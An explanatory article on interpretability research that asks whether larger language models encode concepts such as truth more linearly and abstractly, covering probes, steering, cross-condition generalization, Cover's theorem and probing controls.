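# Whether larger language models represent concepts more linearly and abstractly

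## What it means to represent a concept linearly and abstractly

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers, and a weighted sum of the numbers in one list is often enough to tell whether a review is positive or a statement is true. Several groups have reported that this works better in larger models. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, concluded that larger models also have a more abstract notion of truth, meaning one that covers different topics and sentence forms. It is still unclear how far that conclusion holds and for which concepts, partly because researchers mean several things by "linear", "abstract" and even "larger".

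### From text to vectors

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an update to each token's vector from that vector and those of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes it as the communication channel between layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

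An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. The model's width is the number of entries in that vector, and its depth is the number of layers. For instance, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, worked with LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have 32 layers each, and Gemma-3-12B, which has 48. Such models have widths of several thousand.

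An activation with several thousand entries is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space can stand for a concept. The classic demonstration is *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013), which used a much simpler network that gave each word one vector, whatever the context. The vector for "apple" minus the vector for "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". "King" minus "man" plus "woman" was very near "queen", so "king" minus "queen" pointed in roughly the same direction as "man" minus "woman". On 8,000 grammatical analogies (good is to better as rough is to what?), the best vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing. The regularity was real but approximate, and its strength depended on the test. GloVe, a later set of word vectors,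 scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models encode high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives this idea a precise form. It defines a concept as anything one can vary on its own, such as the gender of a word or the language of a text, and specifies each concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for gender.

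Two kinds of vector come into the definition. Each word y that the model can output has a fixed vector γ(y), and each context x produces a vector λ(x) after the last layer. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The concept male→female then has a linear representation if a single vector g exists such that

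γ(woman) − γ(man) and γ(queen) − γ(king) are both positive multiples of g,

and likewise for every other pair. The differences may vary in length but must share one direction and one sign.

A link to probing follows almost at once. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and take the logarithm:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·g, with α > 0.

The same weighted sum of the context's vector, λ(x)·g, therefore gives the odds for every pair, up to a positive factor. Park and colleagues also prove that the space of contexts contains a companion vector that, when added to λ(x), makes the female word more likely relative to the male one without changing independent concepts, such as capitalization.

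In LLaMA-2-7B, the differences between paired words lined up much better than differences between random words for 26 of the 27 concepts tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. After the prompt "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

The proofs cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where nobody has a comparable guarantee, so evidence for the hypothesis in those layers has to come from experiments. They also argue that the hypothesis becomes testable only once someone specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset. Their survey includes an example of how much the choice of concept matters. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a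 black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

### Probes and steering

A linear probe takes an activation h, computes a weighted sum w·h, and classifies the concept as present if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights w define a direction, which researchers commonly find from labelled examples in one of two ways.

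Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability with an S-shaped function and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The difference-in-means method, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, involves no fitting. One averages the activations of the positive examples (μ⁺) and of the negative ones (μ⁻) and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The two methods can give substantially different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe such a case, which can be shown with four points in two dimensions. Suppose that truth moves an activation along the horizontal axis, to +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second feature, unrelated to truth, moves it two steps forward or back along the diagonal (1, 1).

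| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, second feature high | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, second feature low | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, second feature high | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, second feature low | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction along which truth varies. It still makes a mediocre probe, because the second feature also shifts activations along this direction, and one false statement scores higher than one of the true ones. Logistic regression instead turns toward (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away. That direction is perpendicular to (1, 1), so the second feature doesn't affect the score and the two classes separate perfectly.

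The usual measure for such comparisons is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, three of the four possible true–false pairs are in the right order along (1, 0), so the AUROC is 0.75. All four are in the right order along (1, −1), so the AUROC is 1. The AUROC needs no threshold, which is useful when a probe is applied to new data where the old threshold no longer fits.

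Researchers also use directions to change what a model does. In steering, they add a concept direction to the activations while the model is running and observe the output. Sadeghi and Becker replace h with h + a‖h‖w, where w has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and a sets the strength. In the toy example, adding the difference of means (2, 0) to the false statement at (1, 2) gives (3, 2), its true counterpart. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (2, 1), which the logistic probe scores as true, but this also lowers the second feature from 2 to 1.

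Something similar happens in real models. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions that runs from the difference of means to one that corrects for variation within each class, as (1, −1) does above. For truth and sentiment in three models, the best direction for reading reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. But for truth, that direction shifted the models' answers 21–64% as much as the difference of means did when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

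*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a general reason to distinguish steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations, from probes, which are weights used to read a concept from those activations. Both are stored as lists of numbers, but they are different mathematical objects. If the scale of one axis doubles, the matching entry of the steering vector must double and the matching entry of the probe must halve.

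### Decodable, linear, abstract, used

Discussions of probing easily shift from "a probe can read this concept" to "the model has this concept" to "the model acts on it". This conflates four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

A concept is decodable if a probe identifies it correctly on held-out examples of the same kind as its training data. This is the easiest claim to establish. The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in a sample were mostly about men, a probe for gender could pick up French. Also, when the space has many dimensions and there are few examples, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups.

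A concept is represented linearly when changing it, with everything else fixed, moves the activation along one direction. A linear probe can score well without this. For example, a probe for truth only needs true statements to lie on one side of a boundary and false ones on the other, however scattered they are. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the first property linear representation and the second linear accessibility. In its example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are at an oblique angle, but two probes still recover both concepts perfectly because each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's direction.

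A concept is represented abstractly when its direction stays nearly the same in different contexts. The term comes from neuroscience, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, apply it to neural networks with an example of shapes and colors. Suppose red squares sit at (1, 0) and red circles at (−1, 0), while blue squares sit at (0, 1) and blue circles at (0, −1). A probe trained on all four with weights (1, 1) gives both squares a score of 1 and both circles −1, so it separates the shapes perfectly. A probe trained only on the red shapes has weights (1, 0) and gives both blue shapes a score of 0, so it can't tell them apart. Shape is decodable here, and linear within each color, but it isn't abstract because the direction from circle to square in red is at right angles to the one in blue.

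The definition by Park and colleagues already includes abstraction, since every pair must share one direction, and Yang and colleagues show that perfect alignment across contexts is equivalent to that definition. In practice, researchers use "linear" more loosely. For example, they may find a truth direction with sentences about cities, call truth linear, and leave testing the direction on other topics to later work.

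If a model uses a concept, changing its activations along the concept's direction should change the output to match. Probing cannot establish this causal claim. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly the output of models from four families reacts to small pushes in different directions. In a given context, the reaction was concentrated in a few dozen directions, about 1% of the model's width, and these directions changed with the context. Probes trained on 50 concepts often pointed in directions where the output hardly reacted. Confining the probes to the responsive directions improved steering by 17–118%, depending on the model, and made detection only 3% worse. That small loss suggests that the concepts were readable from several directions and that ordinary probe training does not favor the ones that affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and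 colleagues (2026) report a compatible result in *Decodability is Not Causality*. The features that best matched the weights of a published truth probe were not necessarily those that drove the model's answers.

Successful steering shows that a model responds when someone shifts its activations along a direction. It doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when it processes ordinary text, which is harder to establish.

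### What counts as a larger model

Mikolov and colleagues made an early and unusually clean comparison of model sizes, because they changed the width of the vectors, and with it the number of parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), while training on the same 320 million words. The share of grammatical analogies solved rose from 16.2% with 80 entries per vector to 28.5% with 320 and 34.7% with 640.

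Developers usually release a model family in a few sizes, named by parameter count, such as 7, 13 and 70 billion for LLaMA-2. The larger models are normally also wider, deeper and better at most tasks, and in some families they have seen more text. Any of these differences could explain a finding that "larger" models represent truth better. Greater width gives a probe more numbers to work with, which could raise its score even if nothing about the concept had changed. Greater depth gives the model more steps in which to compute something abstract. Capability matters because a model that has not learned where Hanoi is cannot encode whether a sentence about Hanoi's location is true. Marks and Tegmark kept to simple, uncontroversial statements for that reason.

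The distinction matters because people hope to use probes and steering on models more capable than the ones they have studied, for example to detect when a model outputs something it internally represents as false. Lee and colleagues warn that findings from one model may not hold in the next, which may differ in data or architecture. That risk is smaller if abstraction grows with capability, because a direction found on easy, checkable statements should then also work on unfamiliar ones, and work better in stronger models. If only readability grows, probes will keep scoring better on the kind of data used to train them, but those scores will be little evidence of how well the probes work on statements nobody can check, where a truth probe would be most useful.

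## How linearity and abstraction are measured

A probe may distinguish true from false statements more accurately in a large model than in a small one because the large model represents truth more abstractly, or only because its representations of true and false statements lie further apart. To tell which, researchers compare a concept's direction across contexts. Their main measures come from neuroscience. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced them to study how groups of neurons represent a task.

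### The monkey experiment

Two monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a drink for two of the images but only avoided a delay for the other two. After 50–70 trials the correct responses all reversed without warning, so the monkeys had to track which of two rule sets applied. Rule set, action and reward, each with two values, define eight conditions. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas and treated the firing rates in each area as a vector, like a language model's activation.

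There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. Three of these splits correspond to rule set, action and reward, and most of the rest have no meaning in the task. Linear probes could decode nearly all 35, so good decoding did not show which splits mattered.

The researchers then trained probes on some conditions and tested them on others. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, ordinary probes identified the rule set with about 90% accuracy, but accuracy on unseen conditions was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, before the monkey responded to the image, accuracy was about 90% with ordinary probes and about 80% on unseen conditions.

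Bernardi and colleagues found the same gap in a small artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Linear probes on its last hidden layer could distinguish the two groups almost perfectly for all 35 ways of dividing the digits into groups of four. But when tested on digits left out of their training, only the probes for the two distinctions the network had learned did significantly better than chance.

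The evidence for a link to behavior is weaker. When the monkeys made mistakes, accuracy on unseen conditions dropped by 0.07–0.11, depending on the brain area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also dropped, by 0.05–0.07 on average. This drop was not significant, but its uncertainty was about three times as large as that of the drop on unseen conditions.

### Three measures on four points

Suppose a language model processes true and false statements about cities and about numbers. Averaging the activations within each of the four classes gives four points, here with three coordinates:

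| Class | Truth | Topic | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, city | 1 | 1 | h |
| False, city | −1 | 1 | −h |
| True, number | 1 | −1 | −h |
| False, number | −1 | −1 | h |

The last coordinate depends on the combination of truth and topic, and h sets its size. Subtracting the coordinates for false from those for true gives a truth direction of (2, 0, 2h) for cities and (2, 0, −2h) for numbers.

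**Parallelism** is the cosine of the angle between these directions, which Yang and colleagues write as α. For two directions u and v,

α = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which here equals (1 − h²) / (1 + h²).

The cosine is 1 when h is 0, and it falls as the combination part grows. With more than two contexts, the score is the average cosine over all pairs of directions. In the original version, Bernardi and colleagues also compute this average for every way of matching the classes on one side with those on the other, and keep the highest. That avoids assuming which classes belong together, but it can hide a reversal. If h² is 3, the truth directions for cities and numbers have a cosine of −0.5. Matching true city statements with false number statements, and false city statements with true number statements, gives 0, so the score is 0 instead of −0.5.

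**Cross-condition generalization performance** (CCGP) is the accuracy of a probe on conditions missing from its training data, averaged over the possible choices of training and test conditions. In the example, it is the average accuracy of a probe trained on cities and tested on numbers and a probe trained on numbers and tested on cities. The city probe has weights (1, 0, h), so it gives true number statements a score of 1 − h² and false ones a score of h² − 1. It classifies them correctly when h is below 1, performs at chance when h is 1, and reverses the labels when h is above 1.

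**Shattering dimensionality** is the average accuracy of linear probes over all splits of the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions allow three such splits: by truth, by topic, and a third that groups true city statements with false number statements. When h is 0, the four points form a square and the third split groups opposite corners, so no flat boundary can separate the two groups.

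The table compares four layouts. It assumes very little scatter around the averages and counts inseparable splits as chance, 0.5.

| Layout | Parallelism of truth | CCGP of truth | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, true and false, with no trace of topic | 1 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Square (h = 0) | 1 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Bent square (h = 0.5) | 0.6 | 100% | 1 |
| Tetrahedron (h = 1) | 0 | 50% | 1 |

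In the tetrahedron, every split is readable but truth does not transfer at all. Classes placed at random in a high-dimensional space end up in roughly this arrangement, all about equally far apart. In the two clusters, truth transfers perfectly but nothing else is readable. In the bent square, truth transfers fully and every split is readable, so a model can have both. Bernardi and colleagues found something similar in the monkeys. Several variables transferred to unseen conditions, yet shattering dimensionality was 0.70–0.89, higher than a perfectly regular box-shaped layout with the same CCGP would allow.

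Contexts can share a direction even when CCGP is low. As with the red and blue shapes earlier, a probe trained on both contexts together can still separate the classes, even in the tetrahedron. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about truth probes that fail on new kinds of statement.

High parallelism doesn't guarantee a high CCGP either. If both number classes in the square move three units along the truth axis, true number statements sit at 4 and false ones at 2. The truth directions are still identical, but a city probe with its threshold at 0 labels every number statement true and gets half of them wrong. The AUROC for number statements is still 1. Bernardi and colleagues list other reasons transfer can fail despite parallel directions, such as test classes that lie much closer together than the training classes, or scatter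 that turns the fitted probe away from the line between the class averages.

Reversals occur in practice. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a probe on human brain recordings to tell whether a player's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The probe scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the player had chosen, but 0.32, significantly below chance, for the prey the player had not chosen. For the unchosen prey, left and right were therefore partly swapped along the probe's direction.

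### From parallelism to transfer error

Yang and colleagues derive how often a probe should fail in a new context. Take the difference-in-means direction for cities, scale it to length 1 and apply it to number statements, with the threshold at the midpoint between the two number averages. Let u be the truth direction for numbers. True number statements then have an average score of α‖u‖/2 above the threshold, and false ones lie equally far below it. If the scores within each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the share of errors is

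error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The ratio ‖u‖/2σ measures how well separated the classes are in the new context. The table gives the error for two values of it.

| Parallelism α | Error if ‖u‖/2σ = 3 | Error if ‖u‖/2σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 99.9% |

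If the scatter is the same in all directions and the ratio is 3, a probe trained on number statements misclassifies 0.1% of held-out number statements, whatever the value of α. Probes can therefore reach 99.9% accuracy within each of two topics, while a probe trained on one topic and tested on the other can be anywhere from nearly perfect to mostly wrong.

At a parallelism of 0.5, doubling the separation cuts the transfer error from 7% to 0.1%, even though the angle between the truth directions stays the same. A larger model could therefore show much better transfer solely because its separation is greater.

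In a small network trained on synthetic data, the formula closely matched the measured transfer error as training went on. The formula assumes that the threshold is moved to the new midpoint. This requires some data from the new context, but the data doesn't need labels if true and false statements are equally common. The spread σ is measured along the transferred probe's direction, so it can change when that direction does. Two models with the same α and the same distance between classes may still differ in transfer if activations in one scatter more along the probe's direction.

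### Why raw cosines mislead

Whether a cosine of 0.1 is large depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In 8,192 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.3-70B, the standard deviation is about 0.011, so a cosine of 0.1 would be about nine standard deviations from zero. But activations rarely vary appreciably along that many directions. The number along which they do is the dataset's effective dimensionality, which Ying and colleagues put below 100 for their data in one place and below 200 in another. With an effective dimensionality of 100, the standard deviation would be about 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 would be only one standard deviation from zero.

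Comparing probes by their weights can also be misleading. Along an axis where activations hardly vary, a weight has almost no effect on the scores, so training does little to determine it. Suppose the test data have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The cosine between the weights is −0.92, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. Yet they give almost identical scores, because the data barely vary along the second axis, where the weights differ.

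Ying and colleagues correct for this with the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For probes w_A and w_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) ).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For the two probes above, it is 0.995.

Ying and colleagues trained truth probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on several datasets and tested each probe on the datasets it wasn't trained on. The plain cosine between probes was close to zero for most pairs, including pairs with excellent transfer, such as a probe trained on definitions that reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Across all pairs, a linear fit on the plain cosine explained 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.56), and a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98%.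 In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the plain cosine.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising given that the second probe in each pair was trained on the test domain. Its AUROC there was above 0.95, so its scores closely approximate the correct labels, and any probe whose scores correlate with them will classify well. Computing the Mahalanobis cosine also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the test domain, and those labels could be used to measure transfer directly. The cosine is useful for explaining why probes with unrelated-looking weights agree, but it cannot be used to predict performance in a domain without labels.

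Cosines also depend on how much averaging went into each direction. Yang and colleagues measured translation directions in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, using 18 language pairs with 80 word pairs each. The difference vectors of individual word pairs had an average cosine of only 0.207 with each other, but probes trained on 40 word pairs classified the words in the other 40 by language with 94.4% accuracy. Averaging accounts for much of this contrast, because it tends to cancel the parts specific to each word and keep the part they share. If the vectors had equal lengths and any two had a cosine of 0.207, the averages of two separate sets of 40 would have a cosine of about 0.91. Cosines between single examples therefore can't be compared directly with cosines between class averages.

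### Comparing models of different size

Shattering dimensionality is hard to use for comparing language models. Linear probes can separate every split of eight points in seven dimensions, unless the points happen to lie in fewer dimensions, and even small models have hundreds of dimensions. With few conditions, the score will therefore be near 1 at every model size unless the classes overlap. A higher score in a larger model shows that linear probes can read more distinctions, but it doesn't identify them or show that any of them transfers.

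CCGP is less affected by extra dimensions, since classes placed at random give 50% on average however wide the model is. It also comes closest to measuring what users of probes want to know. But CCGP also rises when classes move further apart, as the error table shows. A rise with model size is therefore evidence of greater abstraction only if separation within each context has stayed about the same or the analysis accounts for it. If two models both score near 100%, CCGP can't distinguish them.

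The Mahalanobis cosine has the same weakness. Suppose the scatter is equal in all directions, there are as many true statements as false ones, and the plain cosine between the transferred probe and the local truth direction stays at 0.5. When ‖u‖/2σ doubles from 3 to 6, the Mahalanobis cosine between the transferred and local probes rises from 0.88 to 0.96.

Parallelism does not depend on the threshold or on the distance between classes, at least when the averages are exact, so it is the most direct measure of abstraction as defined here. With limited data, random error in the averages pulls it toward zero, and the error is larger when activations vary in more directions. A larger model could look less abstract merely because it needs more examples. To account for this, researchers can estimate the same direction twice from separate halves of the data and use the cosine between the two estimates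 as the highest score to expect. Researchers also need a separate chance level for each model, which they can get by shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis.

Yang and colleagues measured both parallelism and transfer accuracy in two stages of the monkey visual system. The later stage had 168 recording sites and the earlier one 88, so they repeatedly drew 88 sites from the later stage to give both the same number of dimensions. Parallelism was still about 0.68 higher in the later stage for both concepts, and transfer accuracy rose from 37% to 60% for one concept and from 39% to 66% for the other. Comparing language models of different widths requires a similar control, although matching the number of entries does not match the effective dimensionality.

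Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, measured decoding accuracy, CCGP and parallelism in Llama and Qwen models. They turned the monkeys' task into text, with made-up words such as "baf" for the images, and reported more abstract geometry in sessions where a model inferred from one error that all the rules had reversed. Further training on such sequences raised parallelism by about 33% and CCGP by about 13%, so the size of an effect depends on the measure used. Larger models also made this inference in a greater share of sessions (r = 0.83 with the logarithm of parameter count). Because that correlation is with behavior, showing that abstraction also grows with model size would require comparing the geometry itself across sizes.

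## Whether rising probe accuracy reflects abstraction or higher dimensionality

The greater width of larger models could itself raise probe scores. It can let a linear probe separate almost any two groups of points, even randomly assigned ones, and it can make some classes separable before training. Probes could therefore distinguish true statements from false ones more easily in a 70-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one, even if the larger model's representations were no more abstract.

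### Counting what a flat boundary can separate

The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how much room a given number of dimensions provides. Take p points in m dimensions and label each one true or false by a coin toss. Cover's theorem requires the points to be in general position, which means that any m of them are linearly independent, with no accidental alignments. Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the probability that some flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups:

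P(p, m) = (1/2)^(p−1) · [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, m−1)] if p > m, and 1 otherwise.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. A probe with an adjustable threshold can also use boundaries that miss the origin, which has the same effect as adding one dimension. For four points in a plane, m is therefore 3 and the probability is (1 + 3 + 3)/8, or 7/8, so a boundary exists for 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

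The proof adds points one at a time. Suppose a boundary separates the first p points correctly. If it can turn until it touches the new point without crossing any of the others, a slight tilt puts the new point on whichever side one likes, so both labels are possible. If it can't, only one label is. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that forcing the boundary through the new point uses up one dimension. The labellings that leave this freedom are therefore as numerous as the separable labellings of p points in m − 1 dimensions. With S(p, m) for the number of separable labellings,

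S(p + 1, m) = S(p, m) + S(p, m − 1),

and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

Any labelling of up to m points is separable, and exactly half of all labellings of 2m points are. In high dimensions, the share of labellings that are separable falls abruptly as points are added. When m is 4,096, it drops from 98% at 8,000 points to 1% at 8,400. The table applies the formula to the widths of the three LLaMA-2 models, leaving out the small effect of the threshold.

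| LLaMA-2 model | Width | All labellings separable up to | Half separable at | Chance for 9,000 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4,096 | 4,096 points | 8,192 points | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 13 billion | 5,120 | 5,120 points | 10,240 points | almost 1 |
| 70 billion | 8,192 | 8,192 points | 16,384 points | almost 1 |

A realistic dataset for a study of truth might have 1,980 statements, which is well below all three widths. If the activations are in general position, a probe can then reach perfect training accuracy for any labels, so that accuracy is not evidence about truth. With 9,000 statements and random labels, a perfect fit would be virtually impossible in the smallest model and nearly certain in the other two, which would look like a striking effect of scale.

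### New statements and effective dimensionality

The theorem concerns only the points used to fit the boundary. In the recursion above, S(p, m − 1) equals S(p, m) when p is smaller than m, because every labelling is separable in both cases. So whatever the labels of the first p points, some separating boundaries put the next point on one side and some on the other. With 1,980 statements in 4,096 dimensions, the training labels alone don't determine the label of the next statement. If the labels are random, a probe gets half of the held-out statements right on average, at any width, so Cover's theorem can't explain a score of 90% on statements the probe has never seen.

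Width also overstates how easily a probe can fit arbitrary labels, since the effective dimensionality of the activations can be below 100, as in some of the data from Ying and colleagues. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extended Cover's theorem to such cases in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. They split the data into components and found that the halfway point is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans, instead of twice the width. If all activations lay in a single 100-dimensional subspace, the halfway point would be 200 statements in each of the three LLaMA-2 models, and fitting 1,980 random labels perfectly would be practically impossible.

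Real activations lie close to a low-dimensional subspace but also vary slightly in the remaining directions, and a probe with no limit on its weights can use those small variations to fit its training labels. Training accuracy is therefore not good evidence of abstraction even when the effective dimensionality is low, although penalizing large weights reduces the influence of the remaining directions.

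### How width can help with new data

Width can still raise held-out accuracy, because a wider network computes more features and some of them may happen to be useful. For example, no straight line can separate a class of points on the horizontal axis of a plane from a class on the vertical axis. But x² − y² is positive on the horizontal axis and negative on the vertical axis (except at the origin), so a linear probe that receives x² and y² can tell the classes apart.

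The network doesn't have to learn such features. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, studied a layer that multiplies its input by random weights and squares the results. They proved that it makes two r-dimensional subspaces linearly separable, with probability at least 1 − δ, once its width is of the order of

(r³ / sin²θ) · log(r / δ),

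where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. Earlier proofs needed a width that grew exponentially. For r around 10, the new result requires something like 1,000 units, compared with e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It also covers every point in the two subspaces apart from the origin, so a suitable probe would work on held-out points too. In experiments, the classes stayed separable as the network was training, and the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needed similar widths.

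In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that a larger network is more likely to increase the linear separability of its hidden layers. They tested this mainly on networks that classify images. They also showed that a purely linear transformation leaves separability unchanged, so the increase comes from new nonlinear features, and copying an activation into a longer vector would not produce it.

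Higher dimensionality can raise probe accuracy without abstraction. Suppose a dataset contains sentences with "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". If the activation is the sum of a vector for "not" and a vector for the adjective, the four averages form a parallelogram with the positive phrases at opposite corners, so no linear probe can separate positive from negative phrases. A wide random layer adds features that respond to particular combinations of words, which lets a probe classify new sentences containing the same four phrases. But the probe performs at chance on sentences with "happy" and "sad", because the random features for those words have no systematic relation to the features for "good" and "bad".

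Many weak cues can have the same effect. Suppose a model encodes k independent surface features, such as the length of a sentence or how common a name is, and the average of each differs by 0.2 standard deviations between true and false statements. With normally distributed features and plenty of training data, the best linear probe classifies new statements with accuracy Φ(0.1√k), which is 54% with one cue, 76% with 50 and 92% with 200. If the cues are specific to one dataset, accuracy on another topic stays at 50% for any k.

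The number of weights in the probe is therefore a weak explanation for rising accuracy on its own. The dimensionality explanation is strongest when it concerns the features a wide model makes available.

### What the usual controls rule out

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, which also gives each model's chance level. If held-out scores stay well above chance after shuffling, information has leaked from the test data into training. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to surface cues as well as to the concept, so a probe may score far higher on the real labels by using only those cues.

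Researchers can partly fix this by shuffling labels only among examples that share a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than controls with labels shuffled within each position in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore did not account for the whole score, though other cues would need their own controls.

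A shuffled-label test also underestimates what a probe can memorize when the same words recur in the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang introduced a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing individual words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

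A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Restricting the linear probe to ten dimensions barely changed its accuracy on the real tags (97.0%) but lowered it to 64.0% on the random ones.

Accuracy and selectivity can also rank two representations differently. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. If greater width also makes word identity easier to read in a large language model, probe accuracy could rise without the model representing grammar any better.

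*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for being unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. High selectivity therefore rules out little except word memorization as the main explanation for a probe's accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. That doesn't follow, because a probe that relies on a correlated cue can also be highly selective.

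Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without using any pattern, which costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, per tag. Both sides train a probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, then train again on everything sent so far, and so on. The total cost is

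L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A pattern that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short code. The table shows the results for ELMo, with a larger probe that has two hidden layers.

| Layer | Accuracy: real / random tags | Description length in kilobits: real / random tags |
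|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

Without compression, the tags would take about 5,000 kilobits. At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the real tags took far fewer bits. Description length is useful for comparing model sizes because it penalizes a probe that reaches high accuracy only by fitting many directions with a lot of data. However, a simple, strong surface cue also produces a short code, so description length does not rule one out.

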